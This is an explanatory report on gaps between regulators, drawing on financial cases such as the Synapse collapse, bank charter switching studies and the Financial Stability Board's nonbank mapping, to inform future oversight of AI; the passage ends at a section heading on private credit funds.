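# Finding AI Risks That No Existing Regulator Covers: What Financial Regulators' Methods Can and Cannot Do

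## What is a gap between regulators, and what kinds are there?

A regulatory gap is a harmful activity that no regulator has the power, information or incentive to address. Most regulators have authority over a single industry or subject, so a harm that spans several of them, or that comes from a new kind of company, can fall outside every regulator's authority. Financial regulators have spent decades looking for such gaps, at first because banks changed their legal form to change supervisors, and later because lending moved out of banks. Governments now face the same problem with artificial intelligence, including AI agents, which take actions such as running code or using websites with little step-by-step direction.

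The 2024 collapse of Synapse, an American financial technology company, is a fairly pure example. Synapse stood between consumer finance apps and the banks that held the apps' money, and kept records of each customer's balance. When it went bankrupt, its records did not match the banks'. According to Wang (2024), reporting for S&P Global, Synapse's books listed about $265 million owed to customers of a dozen or so apps, while its four partner banks held roughly $180 million. By then, customers had been unable to access their money for about a month.

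Jelena McWilliams, the trustee in the bankruptcy, had once chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, so she knew which agencies to ask. Deposit insurance did not apply, because Synapse had failed, not the banks. Synapse had moved some of the money to a brokerage affiliate, but the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects customers of failed brokerages, covers cash that people leave with a broker to buy securities, and these customers thought they had deposits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) supervises mainly banks with at least $10 billion in assets, and all four banks were smaller. The Federal Reserve supervised one of them, Evolve Bank & Trust, but not Synapse. The judge, Martin Barash, called the situation "a crisis", Banking Dive reported, and was unsure what a bankruptcy court could do, since the money did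 not belong to Synapse's estate.

Some regulators acted later. In September 2025 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerages, charged two former executives of Synapse's brokerage arm with supervisory failures (Chmiel, 2025, *Synapse Brokerage Executives Charged Over $100M Customer Fund Freeze*). The CFPB sued Synapse itself and settled for a penalty of one dollar, a token sum meant to open the bureau's fund for victims to Synapse's customers (CFPB, *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc*). The CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund* page lists $46,248,291 for those customers on 28 November 2025, against a shortfall that the bureau puts at $60 million to $90 million. So several bodies had power over part of the arrangement, and two of them used it after the money had gone, but none had supervised the whole.

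### Where a regulator's powers stop

Most American agencies are "creatures of statute" (Gersen, *Designing Agencies*, 2011). Congress creates each one by passing a law that fixes what the agency may do and to whom. An agency that notices a harm outside those limits cannot act on it, however serious the harm.

U.S. courts have recently read the limits on agencies' authority more strictly. When an agency claims broad power over a matter of great economic or political significance, the Supreme Court requires clear evidence that Congress delegated it, and Adler (2024) argues that the same demand is emerging in other areas of administrative law. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges also decide for themselves what a statute authorises, whereas for the previous forty years they had often deferred to the agency's reading. Congress can still deliberately give an agency discretion,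 with words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". But an agency applying an old statute to a new harm has less room to interpret it broadly than it had in 2020.

A sectoral regulator has powers over one industry or subject, such as medicines, banking or data protection. In banking, those powers depend on a charter, the legal licence under which a bank operates, which also determines who supervises it. *Lessons from the History of the U.S. Regulatory Perimeter* (Vardoulakis, Kudiya and colleagues, 2021), written by Federal Reserve staff but not on the Federal Reserve's behalf, describes two layers of law around a bank. The first grants rights to do banking business, and the second sets conditions on those rights, with supervision and enforcement attached. Together they form the regulatory perimeter, the legal boundary between the firms and activities that a regulator may oversee and those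 it may not. *Fenceposts Without a Fence* (Di Lucido, Tabor and Zhang, 2023), by three of the same staff members, develops the argument at length and adds that many other industries have perimeters of their own.

The law that sets the banking perimeter bars banks from ordinary commerce. Vardoulakis and colleagues argue that it is much weaker at keeping other companies from doing bank-like business without bank-like supervision. Synapse is a rough example of a company that did so.

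Regulating what firms do, rather than what they are, may not be a simple way to close these gaps. Activity-based regulation applies rules to an activity, such as lending or dealing in securities, whoever does it. Entity-based regulation applies rules to a type of firm, such as a chartered bank or a registered investment adviser. Vardoulakis and colleagues think the contrast is "largely a red herring" in the United States, because Congress builds its legal categories out of both. For example, a firm is a "depository institution" because it has a bank charter, and it has the charter because it wants to take deposits, which federal law forbids without authorisation and regular examination. As a rough rule, they suggest, a firm's activities determine its legal category, and its category in turn determines its activities.

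The rule applies only to what the legal definition of the activity covers. Judge Barash said in court that the people the apps called "end users" were really depositors, and in everyday terms he was right. Yet Synapse's part in holding their money had not brought it under a bank supervisor. After decades of additions, federal law contains several hundred financial categories, and a careful firm can arrange its business and legal form to fall into the ones it prefers. Lawyers call it regulatory arbitrage when a firm changes its legal form, location or supervisor to face lighter rules while doing much the same thing.

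### Five kinds of gap

Gaps differ in what is missing, and so in what would close them.

Sometimes no regulator has authority over a product. In November 2021 a working group of the US Treasury and the main federal financial regulators reported that stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, fell entirely outside the regulatory perimeter. But Di Lucido and colleagues point to two law professors, Howell Jackson and Morgan Ricks, who thought a surviving section of the Glass-Steagall Act, the 1933 banking law, might already cover stablecoins. Congress settled much of the question in July 2025 by passing a stablecoin law, the GENIUS Act.

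A second possibility is that the authority exists but leaves out the actor or setting involved. In the Synapse case, customers' cash was supposed to be in four partner banks, all of which had deposit insurance. But that insurance pays out only when an insured bank fails, and Synapse, which failed, was an uninsured intermediary.

Legal thresholds exclude anything below a set size. The CFPB's $10 billion asset threshold for supervising banks spares small banks a burden, and exempting each of Synapse's four partner banks was reasonable when considered individually. But the threshold applies to each bank's own assets, so it doesn't account for a middleman like Synapse that spreads customers across several small banks. An $85 million shortfall developed even though none of the four banks came near the threshold.

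Gaps can also arise when several bodies share a matter, because each can leave the work to the others. Fifteen federal agencies have a part in American food safety, according to a review in the law journal Jotwell. Sharing becomes a problem when no particular body is responsible for a job. PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee McWilliams Details New Challenges in Latest Status Report* recounts that in 2024 McWilliams had to write to the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, FINRA, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (which supervises national banks) and the Securities and Exchange Commission. She asked them for consumer protection staff and a public webpage to take customers' questions, though any of the five could presumably have put up the webpage.

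Finally, a regulator may have the power to act but lack the information it needs. Federal examiners were examining Synapse's partner banks well before the collapse. *The FDIC loophole* (2025) describes examinations in 2023 that found poor risk management of financial technology partnerships at Evolve and at Lineage Bank, and Lineage was under a formal order by January 2024. But Synapse held the detailed record of whose money was where. The trustee gave the example of a customer with $50 at one bank, $100 at a second and a $50 overdraft at a third, whose true balance would not appear in any single bank's books. In October 2024 the FDIC proposed that banks in such partnerships keep detailed customer ledgers, to address this lack of information. The FDIC has also continued to act against Lineage, which it can reach. The bank agreed to another consent order, a binding settlement with its regulator,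 in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026).

One case can involve several of these gaps, as Synapse did, and closing one leaves the others open. Complete ledgers would have let examiners see the shortfall sooner, but Synapse would still not have been a supervised company.

### Why shared problems go unattended

The gap that arises from sharing is unusual because the law has provided too many regulators, yet the result looks the same as having none. In 2003, the law professor William Buzbee named this problem the "regulatory commons", comparing it to a shared pasture that every herder uses but none has enough reason to look after.

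Buzbee argues that officials' incentives can leave a harm unregulated. Suppose a harm is spread thinly over many places, and a dozen officials at different agencies and levels of government could each address part of it. An official who does nothing is unlikely to be blamed, because the others did nothing either. One who acts cannot control the others, whose decisions may make the new rule useless, and will find it hard to claim credit for any success. So each official has little to gain politically from acting, and the status quo holds. Buzbee contrasts this with a large body of theory, much of it from public choice (the economic study of political behaviour), that predicts governments will regulate too much.

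Gersen approached the same subject through the design of statutes in his 2006 account of overlapping and underlapping jurisdiction, which he restated in *Designing Agencies*. When Congress assigns authority over a field, it chooses whether to give it to one agency or several, which Gersen calls exclusivity, and whether to cover the whole field or only part of it, which he calls completeness. Overlap occurs where two agencies both receive authority, and underlap where neither does. In practice, the two are hard to tell apart from outside, because a statute that is vague about whether two agencies both have power over something is often just as vague about whether either does.

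A reasonable argument for overlap comes from engineering. A large jet with one dead engine can usually land on the others, and two agencies watching the same risk should likewise miss it less often than one, provided they do not make the same mistakes. Two agencies are also harder for an industry to capture. Gersen cautions that agencies, unlike engines, react to each other. If Congress sees only their joint result, each can do less and rely on the other. He cites a model by the political scientist Michael Ting in which a second agency brings policy closer to what Congress wanted if the agencies' aims are far from those of Congress, but if their aims are similar, free-riding outweighs that benefit and one agency would do better alone.

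Gersen and Buzbee disagree about how agencies respond to unclear boundaries between them. Gersen thinks Congress may leave a boundary unclear on purpose, so that agencies compete to build expertise and claim the new field. In Buzbee's account, officials in much the same position do nothing. Which of them is right depends on what agencies want, and Gersen concedes that nobody really knows. The evidence that agencies always try to expand is mixed, and some avoid a field that promises controversy or a quarrel with another agency. Probably both patterns occur, with agencies competing for matters that bring budget and credit and avoiding those that bring mostly blame. If so, the harms most likely to go unclaimed are those that are spread across many people and bring little credit to the agency that addresses them.

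Agencies have also denied having power that they might have used. For many years the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) insisted that its statute gave it no authority over tobacco. The FDA later claimed that authority, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it had none. The Environmental Protection Agency told the Court that it could not regulate greenhouse gases, and the Court ruled in 2007 that it could. An agency's own account of the limits of its powers is therefore weak evidence of a gap.

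### Unknown gaps and known ones

After the tobacco ruling, everyone concerned knew about the gap. The FDA wanted the power to regulate tobacco, the Court had explained that it lacked that power, and the harm was among the best documented in medicine. Congress still took until 2009 to close the gap. Because the gap was already known, better detection would not have helped. A good search can help with an unknown gap, which is one that nobody able to close it has yet recognised.

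Known gaps may stay open because the agency that sees the problem lacks the power to fix it, while the legislature that has the power is busy with other matters. People also profit from gaps. Di Lucido and colleagues observe that in calm markets firms' escape from regulation goes unaddressed and brings real gains in efficiency, so the case for closing a gap is weakest when closing it would cost least. Vardoulakis and colleagues trace a history in which the regulatory perimeter usually moves after a crisis or a scandal.

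The line between the two depends on who knows about the gap and how precisely. In November 2021 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, said publicly that some financial technology companies were offering what looked like the full range of banking services, and proposed a way to regulate them. By 2023 examiners had documented weak controls at two of Synapse's banks. The general hazard was therefore on record, but the difference of tens of millions of dollars between Synapse's ledger and the banks' balances seems to have become clear only in the bankruptcy court.

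## How did banks escape scrutiny by changing charters, and how was it detected?

American bank regulators have long known that a bank can escape a supervisor it dislikes by changing its charter, which bankers call a charter conversion or charter flip. In 1974 Arthur Burns, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told a convention of bankers it was a "well-understood fact" that banks sometimes played the agencies off against one another. But until after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the evidence that conversions weakened supervision was mostly anecdotal, and an economist who had looked for harm had found little.

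### How a bank changes supervisor

A commercial bank holds either a national charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which then supervises it, or a state charter from a state banking department. A state bank has two supervisors, the state department and either the Federal Reserve, if the bank is a member of the Federal Reserve System, or the FDIC, if it is not. Until 2011, savings institutions that mostly made home loans, known as thrifts, could also have a federal charter under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). A bank that switches between a national and a state charter therefore replaces all its regular supervisors at once.

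The bank usually begins by talking privately with the agency it wants to join. It then files an application, which becomes public, and the new agency decides whether to accept it, sometimes after its own examination. Before the crisis, the bank did not need its current agency's consent. Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, put the usual wait at 15 to 30 days and noted that the new agency generally did not examine strong, well-managed applicants first.

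Agencies have a financial reason to want more banks. The OCC draws almost all its budget from fees on national banks, and state departments charge the banks they charter, so an agency loses fees when a bank leaves. Rosen reports that the OCC lost fees worth 2 percent of its budget when Chase Manhattan chose a state charter after a merger in 1995, and that New York's banking department lost 27 percent of its revenue when Chase's successor returned to a national charter in 2004. Losses like these give an agency a reason to keep a large bank content, though it also has a reason to be strict, since people will blame it if the bank fails.

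Supervisors sum up their opinion of a bank in its CAMELS rating. Examiners grade capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, then give an overall rating from 1, the best, to 5, the worst. Supervisors consider a bank with a 1 or 2 fundamentally sound. A bank with a 3 faces more frequent examinations, often pays higher fees, and can expect informal demands to fix its problems. Formal enforcement usually comes at 4 or 5. Banks therefore have good reason to avoid a downgrade from 2 to 3. All the agencies use the same scale, but examiners have to use judgement, particularly about management.

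### Countrywide and Colonial

In November 2006 Countrywide Financial, a very large mortgage lender, confirmed that it would give up its national bank charter and move $88.9 billion of assets to a thrift charter. The OTS would replace the OCC as the bank's regulator and the Federal Reserve as the holding company's regulator. Countrywide said it preferred one main regulator to two, and that the OTS's focus on housing suited its business.

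Outsiders suggested other reasons for Countrywide's switch, according to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006). Six weeks earlier, the federal banking agencies had issued guidelines on alternative mortgages, which included loans with very low initial payments. People in the industry expected the OTS to apply them less strictly than the other agencies would, and one thrift executive called it "a little more relaxed". Thrifts also had firmer legal protection from state lending laws. The OTS needed the business, because Citigroup had decided that year to move $174 billion out of its thrift charters and Capital One was moving most of its retail banking to a national bank.

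Countrywide's conversion took effect in March 2007. Patricia McCoy, a law professor, told a House subcommittee two years later that the OTS had reportedly promised Countrywide's executives to be "less antagonistic". McCoy (2009) also said in *Prepared Statement of Patricia A. McCoy* that the OTS promoted the deputy director of Countrywide's region six months after the switch, which some observers saw as a reward. Her account is second-hand, and she was arguing for a new consumer agency at the time. It is somewhat plausible given the OTS's record, since the agency also supervised Washington Mutual and the insurer AIG. The effect of the switch is hard to judge because the housing boom was nearly over by March 2007, so Countrywide had probably made most of its worst loans under its previous supervisors.

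Colonial Bank, in Alabama, changed its federal supervisor three times in eleven years. In 1997 it kept its state charter but joined the Federal Reserve System, which moved it from the FDIC's supervision to the Federal Reserve's. It took a national charter in 2003, then returned to a state charter and FDIC supervision in 2008. It failed in August 2009. Barr (2010) reported in *Colonial failure gets more expensive* that by the following April the FDIC had raised its estimate of its loss by $1 billion, to $3.8 billion.

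The OCC rated Colonial 2 in 2007, but by 2008 its examiners had found enough to pursue a downgrade, and the OCC believed this was why Colonial made its last change of charter. However, the causes of the bank's failure went well beyond its choice of supervisor. The FDIC inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Colonial Bank, Montgomery, Alabama* (2010) lists heavy lending for land and construction, risky mortgage securities, weak underwriting and an alleged fraud in the unit that financed mortgage lenders. The OCC, the FDIC and Alabama's banking department had each raised concerns about how the bank managed risk. So the change of charter did not hide Colonial's problems from its supervisors, though it may have given the bank some time.

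The failures of two smaller banks show how switching charters can delay scrutiny even when no one intends to be lenient. Silverton Bank took a national charter in August 2007 with a rating of 2, although OCC examiners had found significant weaknesses that May. The OCC did not fully examine the bank until June 2008, 17 months after the Federal Reserve's last full examination, even though the limit for such a bank was 12 months. It then rated Silverton 5. Vineyard Bank also received a 2 from the OCC before it converted in 2006. An OCC official later said the agency had not known about some steps Vineyard's previous regulators had taken to deal with its problems, and would have rated it differently if it had known.

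### Do banks get better ratings by switching?

In *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (2014), Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, tried to replace anecdotes like these with a measurement. He had the results of on-site examinations of commercial banks from 1993 to 2012, including the ratings.

In the raw comparison, switching charters appears to have helped banks get better ratings. Among national banks rated 3, about one third of those that kept their charters got a better rating at the next examination, against roughly two thirds of those that switched. Among state banks rated 3, the figures were about one third for those that kept their charters and one half for those that switched.

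That doesn't show that switching caused the improvement. Agencies are supposed to turn away unsafe applicants, so the banks they accepted may already have been recovering. Supervisors may also disagree in good faith about a bank. If so, banks will tend to end up with whichever agency thinks best of them, even if no agency favours newcomers.

Rezende needed an instrument, meaning something that made some banks more likely to switch charters but had no other connection with their ratings. Banks do switch to save on fees, but a bank's actual fees depend partly on its rating. Rezende therefore calculated what each bank would have paid the OCC, and what it would have paid its state, if it had a good rating and no other national banks in its group. These hypothetical fees depended only on the bank's size, the state and the year.

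Size can also affect ratings, so the model includes a smooth curve for the effect of a bank's assets. The result then comes mainly from the unevenness of the fee schedules. Under New York's 2012 schedule, for example, a state bank with slightly under $50 million in assets paid about $13,000 a year, and one with slightly over that amount paid almost $37,000. The OCC would have charged either bank about $31,000. Two nearly identical banks therefore faced opposite incentives, and any systematic difference in their later ratings is more likely to come from switching.

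The model has two equations. A bank gets a rating of 3 or worse when

r = Xβ + γS + u

is zero or more, and it switches charters when

s = Zα + v

is zero or more. Here X is the bank's observable condition, including its size and previous rating, and S is 1 if it switched in the past year and 0 if not. Z is X plus the hypothetical fees. The terms u and v stand for everything the data leave out, and the model lets them be correlated, because a hidden weakness might affect both a bank's rating and its wish to leave. A negative γ means that switching itself makes a poor rating less likely. (Both equations also adjust for the state and the year.)

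Without the fees in the model, the estimates suggested that switching to a state charter cut a national bank's chance of a rating of 3 or worse from 12 percent to 5 percent. With the fees included, the chance fell to almost zero, as it did for state banks that switched to national charters. The unobserved traits that made banks switch were positively correlated with those that made their ratings worse, at roughly 0.5 for national banks. We'd expect the opposite if only the healthiest banks had managed to switch.

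The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Only 386 of the roughly 86,000 examinations in the main sample followed a switch. The estimates hardly changed when Rezende used different fees as the instrument, but Rezende concedes that they depend on the model's statistical assumptions as well as on the fees. The state fees came from schedules collected in 2013 and applied to earlier years. The sample included only banks with $20 million to $500 million in assets, far smaller than Countrywide or Colonial.

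Bank failures provide a separate check on whether newcomers get generous ratings. If they do, a switcher rated 2 should be riskier than another bank rated 2. Rezende took banks with good ratings at the end of 2006 and followed them through 2012. Among banks rated 1, those that had switched charters between 2003 and 2006 failed at about three times the rate of those that hadn't. Among banks rated 2, the switchers' failure rate was about 50 percent higher. In a fuller model, which covered banks of all sizes and adjusted for their finances and ratings, a switch in the past four years raised the chance of failing in a given year by 173 percent, from 0.27 percent to 0.74 percent.

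When Rezende left ratings out of that model, the difference was no longer statistically significant. So there is only weak evidence that switchers were riskier than other banks in general, but stronger evidence that they were riskier than their ratings suggested. Rezende points out that these results do not show that switching made banks fail.

### The same bank under two examiners

Researchers can test whether supervisors differ without relying on banks that choose to switch charters. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns examining many state banks every 12 or 18 months, on a fixed schedule that the banks don't control. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012 working paper, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014) used this rotation to compare how state and federal examiners treated the same bank.

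Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. The difference appeared in every component of the rating and was larger for the Federal Reserve than for the FDIC. Banks reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits under federal examiners, and some of these changes began as the federal agency's turn to examine them approached. States whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners had more bank failures and more banks close to failing.

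Agarwal and colleagues suggest that state examiners may be softer partly because of fees. These banks pay fees to the state but not to the federal agency, and the gap between state and federal examiners was wider for larger banks, which pay more. The researchers describe this evidence as suggestive.

The state supervisors' professional association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, or CSBS (2012), objected in a letter to the four economists that March, arguing that the study had misunderstood how examinations work. It said state and federal agencies share findings, often meet with a bank's management together, and can change a rating between examinations, so it is wrong to credit a rating to whichever agency led the visit. CSBS also rejected the idea that the harsher rating must be the right one. It said there was no evidence that banks had captured state supervisors, and pointed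 out that 86 percent of the observations involved the FDIC, which was more likely than the states to upgrade banks as well as to downgrade them.

The point about coordination is weaker than it looks. If both agencies contribute to every rating, their ratings should be more alike, which makes a twofold difference in downgrades more striking. The point about harshness is stronger. A stricter examiner may be wrong, and local economies could partly explain the higher failure rates in lenient states. The FDIC's readiness to upgrade also suggests that federal examiners may simply have changed ratings more often, at least in that part of the sample. But a bank can gain by shopping for a supervisor only if supervisors differ, so for the question of charter conversion, that difference matters more than which examiner was right.

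### The case for letting banks choose

Differences between supervisors can also be useful. A bank that wants to sell insurance or expand across the country may do better under an agency that understands that business, and an agency that might lose banks to another supervisor has a reason to drop pointless rules. A single regulator could be too cautious, since it takes the blame for failures and gets little credit for allowing beneficial activities.

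Rosen tested whether banks switched federal supervisors to take risks at the public's expense or to find a supervisor that suited them better. The data covered the 2,298 times American banks changed federal supervisor between 1977 and 2003. Just over a tenth of banks switched at least once. About a third of the switches came with a merger, and Rosen left those out of the main analysis. If banks were switching to take risks, failures should have risen, whereas a better match should have raised profits without extra failures.

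On the whole, Rosen found the second pattern. In the years after a switch, banks' return on assets rose by about a tenth of its average level, and almost all of this came from switches after 1991. Banks held less capital relative to their assets, but 1.46 percent of those that switched failed within five years, compared with the 1.82 percent predicted by a model based on their finances at the time of the switch. The difference was not statistically significant. Another of Rosen's models found that banks that switched after 1991 were more likely to fail than similar banks. Rosen's explanation was that this model compared them with banks that already earned the higher profits the switchers reached only after switching. The switchers were still no more likely to fail, Rosen argued, than their position before the switch implied.

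In *Charter Flips by National Banks* (2002), Gary Whalen, an economist at the OCC, studied which national banks switched to state charters. He followed 2,298 banks (the match with Rosen's figure is a coincidence) from 1994 to 2001, and 110 of them switched. Some of the findings fit the efficiency argument. Banks were more likely to leave if they faced more competition, or if many other national banks in their state had already left, presumably because the state charter offered some advantage there.

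Others fit it less well. Worse ratings made banks more likely to leave, up to a rating between 2 and 3. Beyond that, the likelihood fell, perhaps because new supervisors would not take banks in serious trouble. By Whalen's estimates, a formal enforcement action multiplied a bank's odds of leaving by roughly 2.6 to 3. Whalen suggested that these banks might have wanted a more compatible supervisor or resented the one they had, but that the OCC might also have pushed them out.

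Rosen and Rezende disagree less than they seem to. Rosen asked whether banks that switched charters failed more often than their finances predicted, while Rezende asked whether they failed more often than their ratings implied. A bank can switch for good business reasons, earn more, and still get a better rating than it deserves. Their study periods also differed. Rosen's failure data ended in 2004, after a long period with very few bank failures, while Rezende's ran through the crisis, and lax supervision may not raise failure rates until a downturn.

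Together, the studies make it fairly likely that supervisors differ and that newcomers got better ratings than similar banks already under the same agency. They don't show why, because the pattern Rezende found would appear whether the new agency wanted the bank's fees or didn't yet know its weaknesses. The Vineyard case looks more like ignorance. The studies also can't measure how competition affects the banks that stay, as Rezende acknowledges. If an agency goes easier on all its banks to keep them from leaving, comparing switchers with stayers will understate the damage.

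### The remedies, and new interest in 2026

In July 2009, a month before Colonial failed, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the banking agencies agree common standards, issued a statement on charter conversions. Banks were to convert only for legitimate business and strategic reasons, and agencies were not to consider a request while a serious enforcement action was pending. The new supervisor was expected to keep the bank's existing rating and any programme of corrections, and to ask the old supervisor about planned downgrades as well as existing ones. If the bank had a rating of 3, 4 or 5, or was about to get one, the new supervisor also had to consult the FDIC and the Federal Reserve.

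In 2010 Congress put part of this into law in Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which generally prohibits a bank from converting its charter while it is under a formal order, or a memorandum of understanding with its supervisor, over a "significant supervisory matter". The law allows an exception if certain conditions are met, including that the agency that took the action does not object. The bank must also send its application to both its current and its prospective federal agency, according to the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* (2012). Dodd-Frank also abolished the OTS.

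These rules would have made Colonial's last move harder, mainly because the OCC's planned downgrade would have followed the bank to the FDIC. Section 612 alone might not have stopped the move, since it bans only banks under an order or memorandum from switching, and the OCC was still pursuing a downgrade. Countrywide might have passed both tests because it gave business reasons for its move, but abolishing the OTS would have stopped it. Rezende's data end in 2012, too early to show whether the restrictions worked.

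Charter conversions have continued to raise doubts. After the bank formed by merging New York Community Bancorp and Flagstar ran into trouble, Federal Financial Analytics (2024), a consultancy, criticised the OCC for approving conversions in 2022 as part of the merger. A bank can be in good standing when it converts and still be taking on more than it can manage.

Interest in charter conversions has grown again. In March 2026 a banking lawyer told Bank Director magazine that more banks were considering one, and that about as many wanted to leave the national system as to join it. The lawyer warned that applying just before a supervisor issues criticism would look like an attempt to escape scrutiny (Alix, 2026, *Does Your Bank's Charter Align With Its Strategy?*). Some reasons for converting have little to do with lenient supervision. For example, several states have tried to apply their own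 interest rate caps to loans from banks chartered elsewhere, which makes a national charter more attractive to consumer lenders.

Banks also have more familiar reasons to change charters. Rising fees and fear of punitive action under the new state regulator, Rohit Chopra, may push some California banks towards a federal charter (Kline, 2026, *Why some California-licensed banks may seek federal charters*). CBW Bank, a Kansas bank that works with financial technology companies, applied in 2026 to convert to an OCC charter and plans to offer digital asset services (Lucy, 2026, *CBW Bank applies to OCC for bank charter conversion*).

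The hardest case for section 612 came in August, when Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Federal Reserve and the OCC to question why United Texas Bank had been able to change charters while under a cease-and-desist order over its money laundering controls (Sanneh 2026, *Warren presses OCC to revoke United Texas Bank charter*). If the order concerned a significant supervisory matter, as it presumably did, the conversion was lawful only under the exception. The protection therefore depends on whether the bank's old supervisor is willing to object. An agency may not object if it is glad to be rid of a difficult bank, which was one of Whalen's possible explanations for conversions in the 1990s.

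### Migration tracking

Migration tracking means watching for firms or activities that move towards lighter oversight. It suits banking unusually well because every insured bank files a quarterly financial report, from which Rosen, Whalen and Rezende could each tell which banks had changed supervisor and when. The next step is to set aside moves with an obvious innocent cause, such as a merger, and check the condition of the remaining banks when they moved. The final step is to compare these banks with similar ones that stayed and see what happens to both groups.

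Tracking can also help predict which banks will leave. Whalen's model flagged the 30 percent of national banks that seemed most likely to leave in each quarter. Over 2000 and 2001, it flagged 20 of the 31 banks that left in the same quarter, and 19 of 27 when it looked two quarters ahead. That is about twice as many as random selection would have caught. It also produced many false alarms. In the second quarter of 2001, for instance, it flagged six of the eight banks that left, along with 428 that did not leave by the end of that year. The list would be useless for choosing banks to investigate for misconduct, but it might help an agency decide which banks to examine before they leave.

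Anyone can see that a bank has changed supervisor, but usually only supervisors know its rating. CSBS said it could not check the calculations in *Inconsistent Regulators* because it did not have the same access to ratings. An outside researcher could have found Colonial's three moves in public records but would not have known about the downgrade the OCC was planning.

The bigger problem was time, because conversions are rare and failures rarer, so it takes many years of data to show a pattern. Whalen reported in 2002 that banks under enforcement action were more likely to leave, more than four years before Countrywide's announcement. But the study that tied switching to better ratings and more failures came out in 2014, five years after Colonial failed and four years after Congress restricted conversions. Individual moves were easier to spot. *American Banker* raised the possibility that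 Countrywide wanted a more tolerant regulator as soon as the company confirmed its plans, but no one with the power to stop the move did so.

Tracking conversions also misses cases where the threat of leaving is enough to make a regulator loosen its rules. According to McCoy's testimony, national banks lobbied the OCC for the same protection from state lending laws that thrifts had, and the OCC granted it in 2004, knowing that the banks might otherwise become thrifts. A count of conversions would not have shown this change, although it loosened the rules for every national bank. Bank reports also miss lending that moves outside banking. As McCoy noted, a mortgage lender can operate without a bank charter, and one that does so no longer appears in the data that revealed charter conversions.

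## How do financial regulators map activity outside their reach?

Nonbanks (financial firms without a bank charter, such as funds, brokers and finance companies) do not file the reports that make migration tracking possible, so regulators look for risks among them in other ways. They sort firms by what they do, search the statutes for activities that no authority covers, and ask many firms at once how they would respond to the same shock.

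### Sorting firms by what they do

The widest search is a yearly count of the world's nonbanks by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body through which national authorities coordinate financial regulation. The FSB has no legal power over firms or countries, so it depends on its members for data. *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) reports the fifteenth count, with figures for the end of 2024. It covers 29 jurisdictions that together produce more than 90 percent of global GDP. The FSB had not published a newer edition by late November 2026.

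The FSB uses function-based mapping, sorting firms by what they do and the risk this creates, whatever their legal label. It starts by covering as much of the financial system as possible, mainly using national financial accounts, which record what each sector of an economy owns and owes. Most countries already compile these accounts in roughly comparable form, and national authorities add some detail from supervisory and public data. The FSB then counts as a nonbank any financial institution that is not a bank, a central bank or a public financial institution. By that definition, nonbanks held $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51 percent of global financial assets, while banks held 38 percent. Nonbanks' assets grew by 9.4 percent that year, twice as fast as banks' assets.

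This total is a poor measure of risk because it includes pension funds, whose members can't all demand their money at once, and funds that simply hold shares. Each jurisdiction then identifies the nonbanks that help to provide credit in ways that could make them fragile, as banks are. Some borrow for short periods and lend for long ones (maturity transformation), or promise investors quick access to cash while holding assets that are hard to sell (liquidity transformation). Others invest with a lot of borrowed money, or pass on the risk of default but can still end up bearing some of the losses. Authorities also look for regulatory arbitrage that could undermine the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis.

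Authorities then sort the firms they have kept into five economic functions, which the FSB introduced in 2013.

| Economic function | Typical firms | Assets, end of 2024 ($ trillion) | Share of narrow measure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled investment that is open to runs | Money market funds, bond funds, credit hedge funds | 58.1 | 76.1 |
| Lending that depends on short-term funding | Finance, leasing and consumer credit companies | 6.1 | 8.0 |
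| Market trading services that depend on short-term funding | Broker-dealers | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| Guarantees and insurance for credit | Credit insurers, financial guarantors | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Packaging loans into securities | Securitisation vehicles | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Not assigned to a function | Various | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The FSB calls the result the narrow measure. It came to $76.3 trillion, or 15.4 percent of financial assets. (This percentage has a slightly different base from the 51 percent above, which covers the whole euro area. The narrow measure covers only the eight euro countries that take part individually.)

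Regulators classify firms more by what they do than by what they are called. Most broker-dealers in the narrow measure count as providers of market services, but South Korea puts some of its broker-dealers among the guarantors because they guarantee securitisations and give them lines of credit. These Korean firms hold about a fifth of the assets in that small category. Chinese trust companies appear under securitisation for a similar reason. A fund that holds both shares and debt counts as providing credit if at least 20 percent of its assets are credit assets. An authority that knows what a new kind of firm does can therefore classify it before any law defines it.

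Authorities classify each firm as if nobody had used any safeguards. A bond fund may have the right to slow withdrawals, and a money market fund may have to hold very safe assets, but both stay in the narrow measure. The FSB uses this approach to keep results consistent between countries. Safeguards differ, and so do opinions about how well they work. If each country subtracted the risks it thought it had dealt with, the countries most confident in their own rules would report the least risk. A fund could also be left out of the count because of a safeguard that later failed.

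The narrow measure may overstate the danger, as the FSB acknowledges. It is also a poor estimate of how much finance is unregulated, because it includes regulated entities such as American money market funds, which have had detailed rules for decades. The FSB reports on safeguards separately, periodically reviewing a different function. For securitisation, it found that 72 percent of the participating jurisdictions, with more than 96 percent of the market, had fully adopted international recommendations meant to give the firms that package loans a stake in how the loans perform.

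The FSB does make one large deduction for supervision. It leaves out any nonbank that belongs to a banking group if the group's supervisors include it in their requirements for the whole group. This removes about 61 percent of all broker-dealers' assets. The deduction is reasonable if the aim is to find what bank supervisors don't already oversee, but it makes the narrow measure depend partly on who owns a firm.

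### Why most private credit funds drop out

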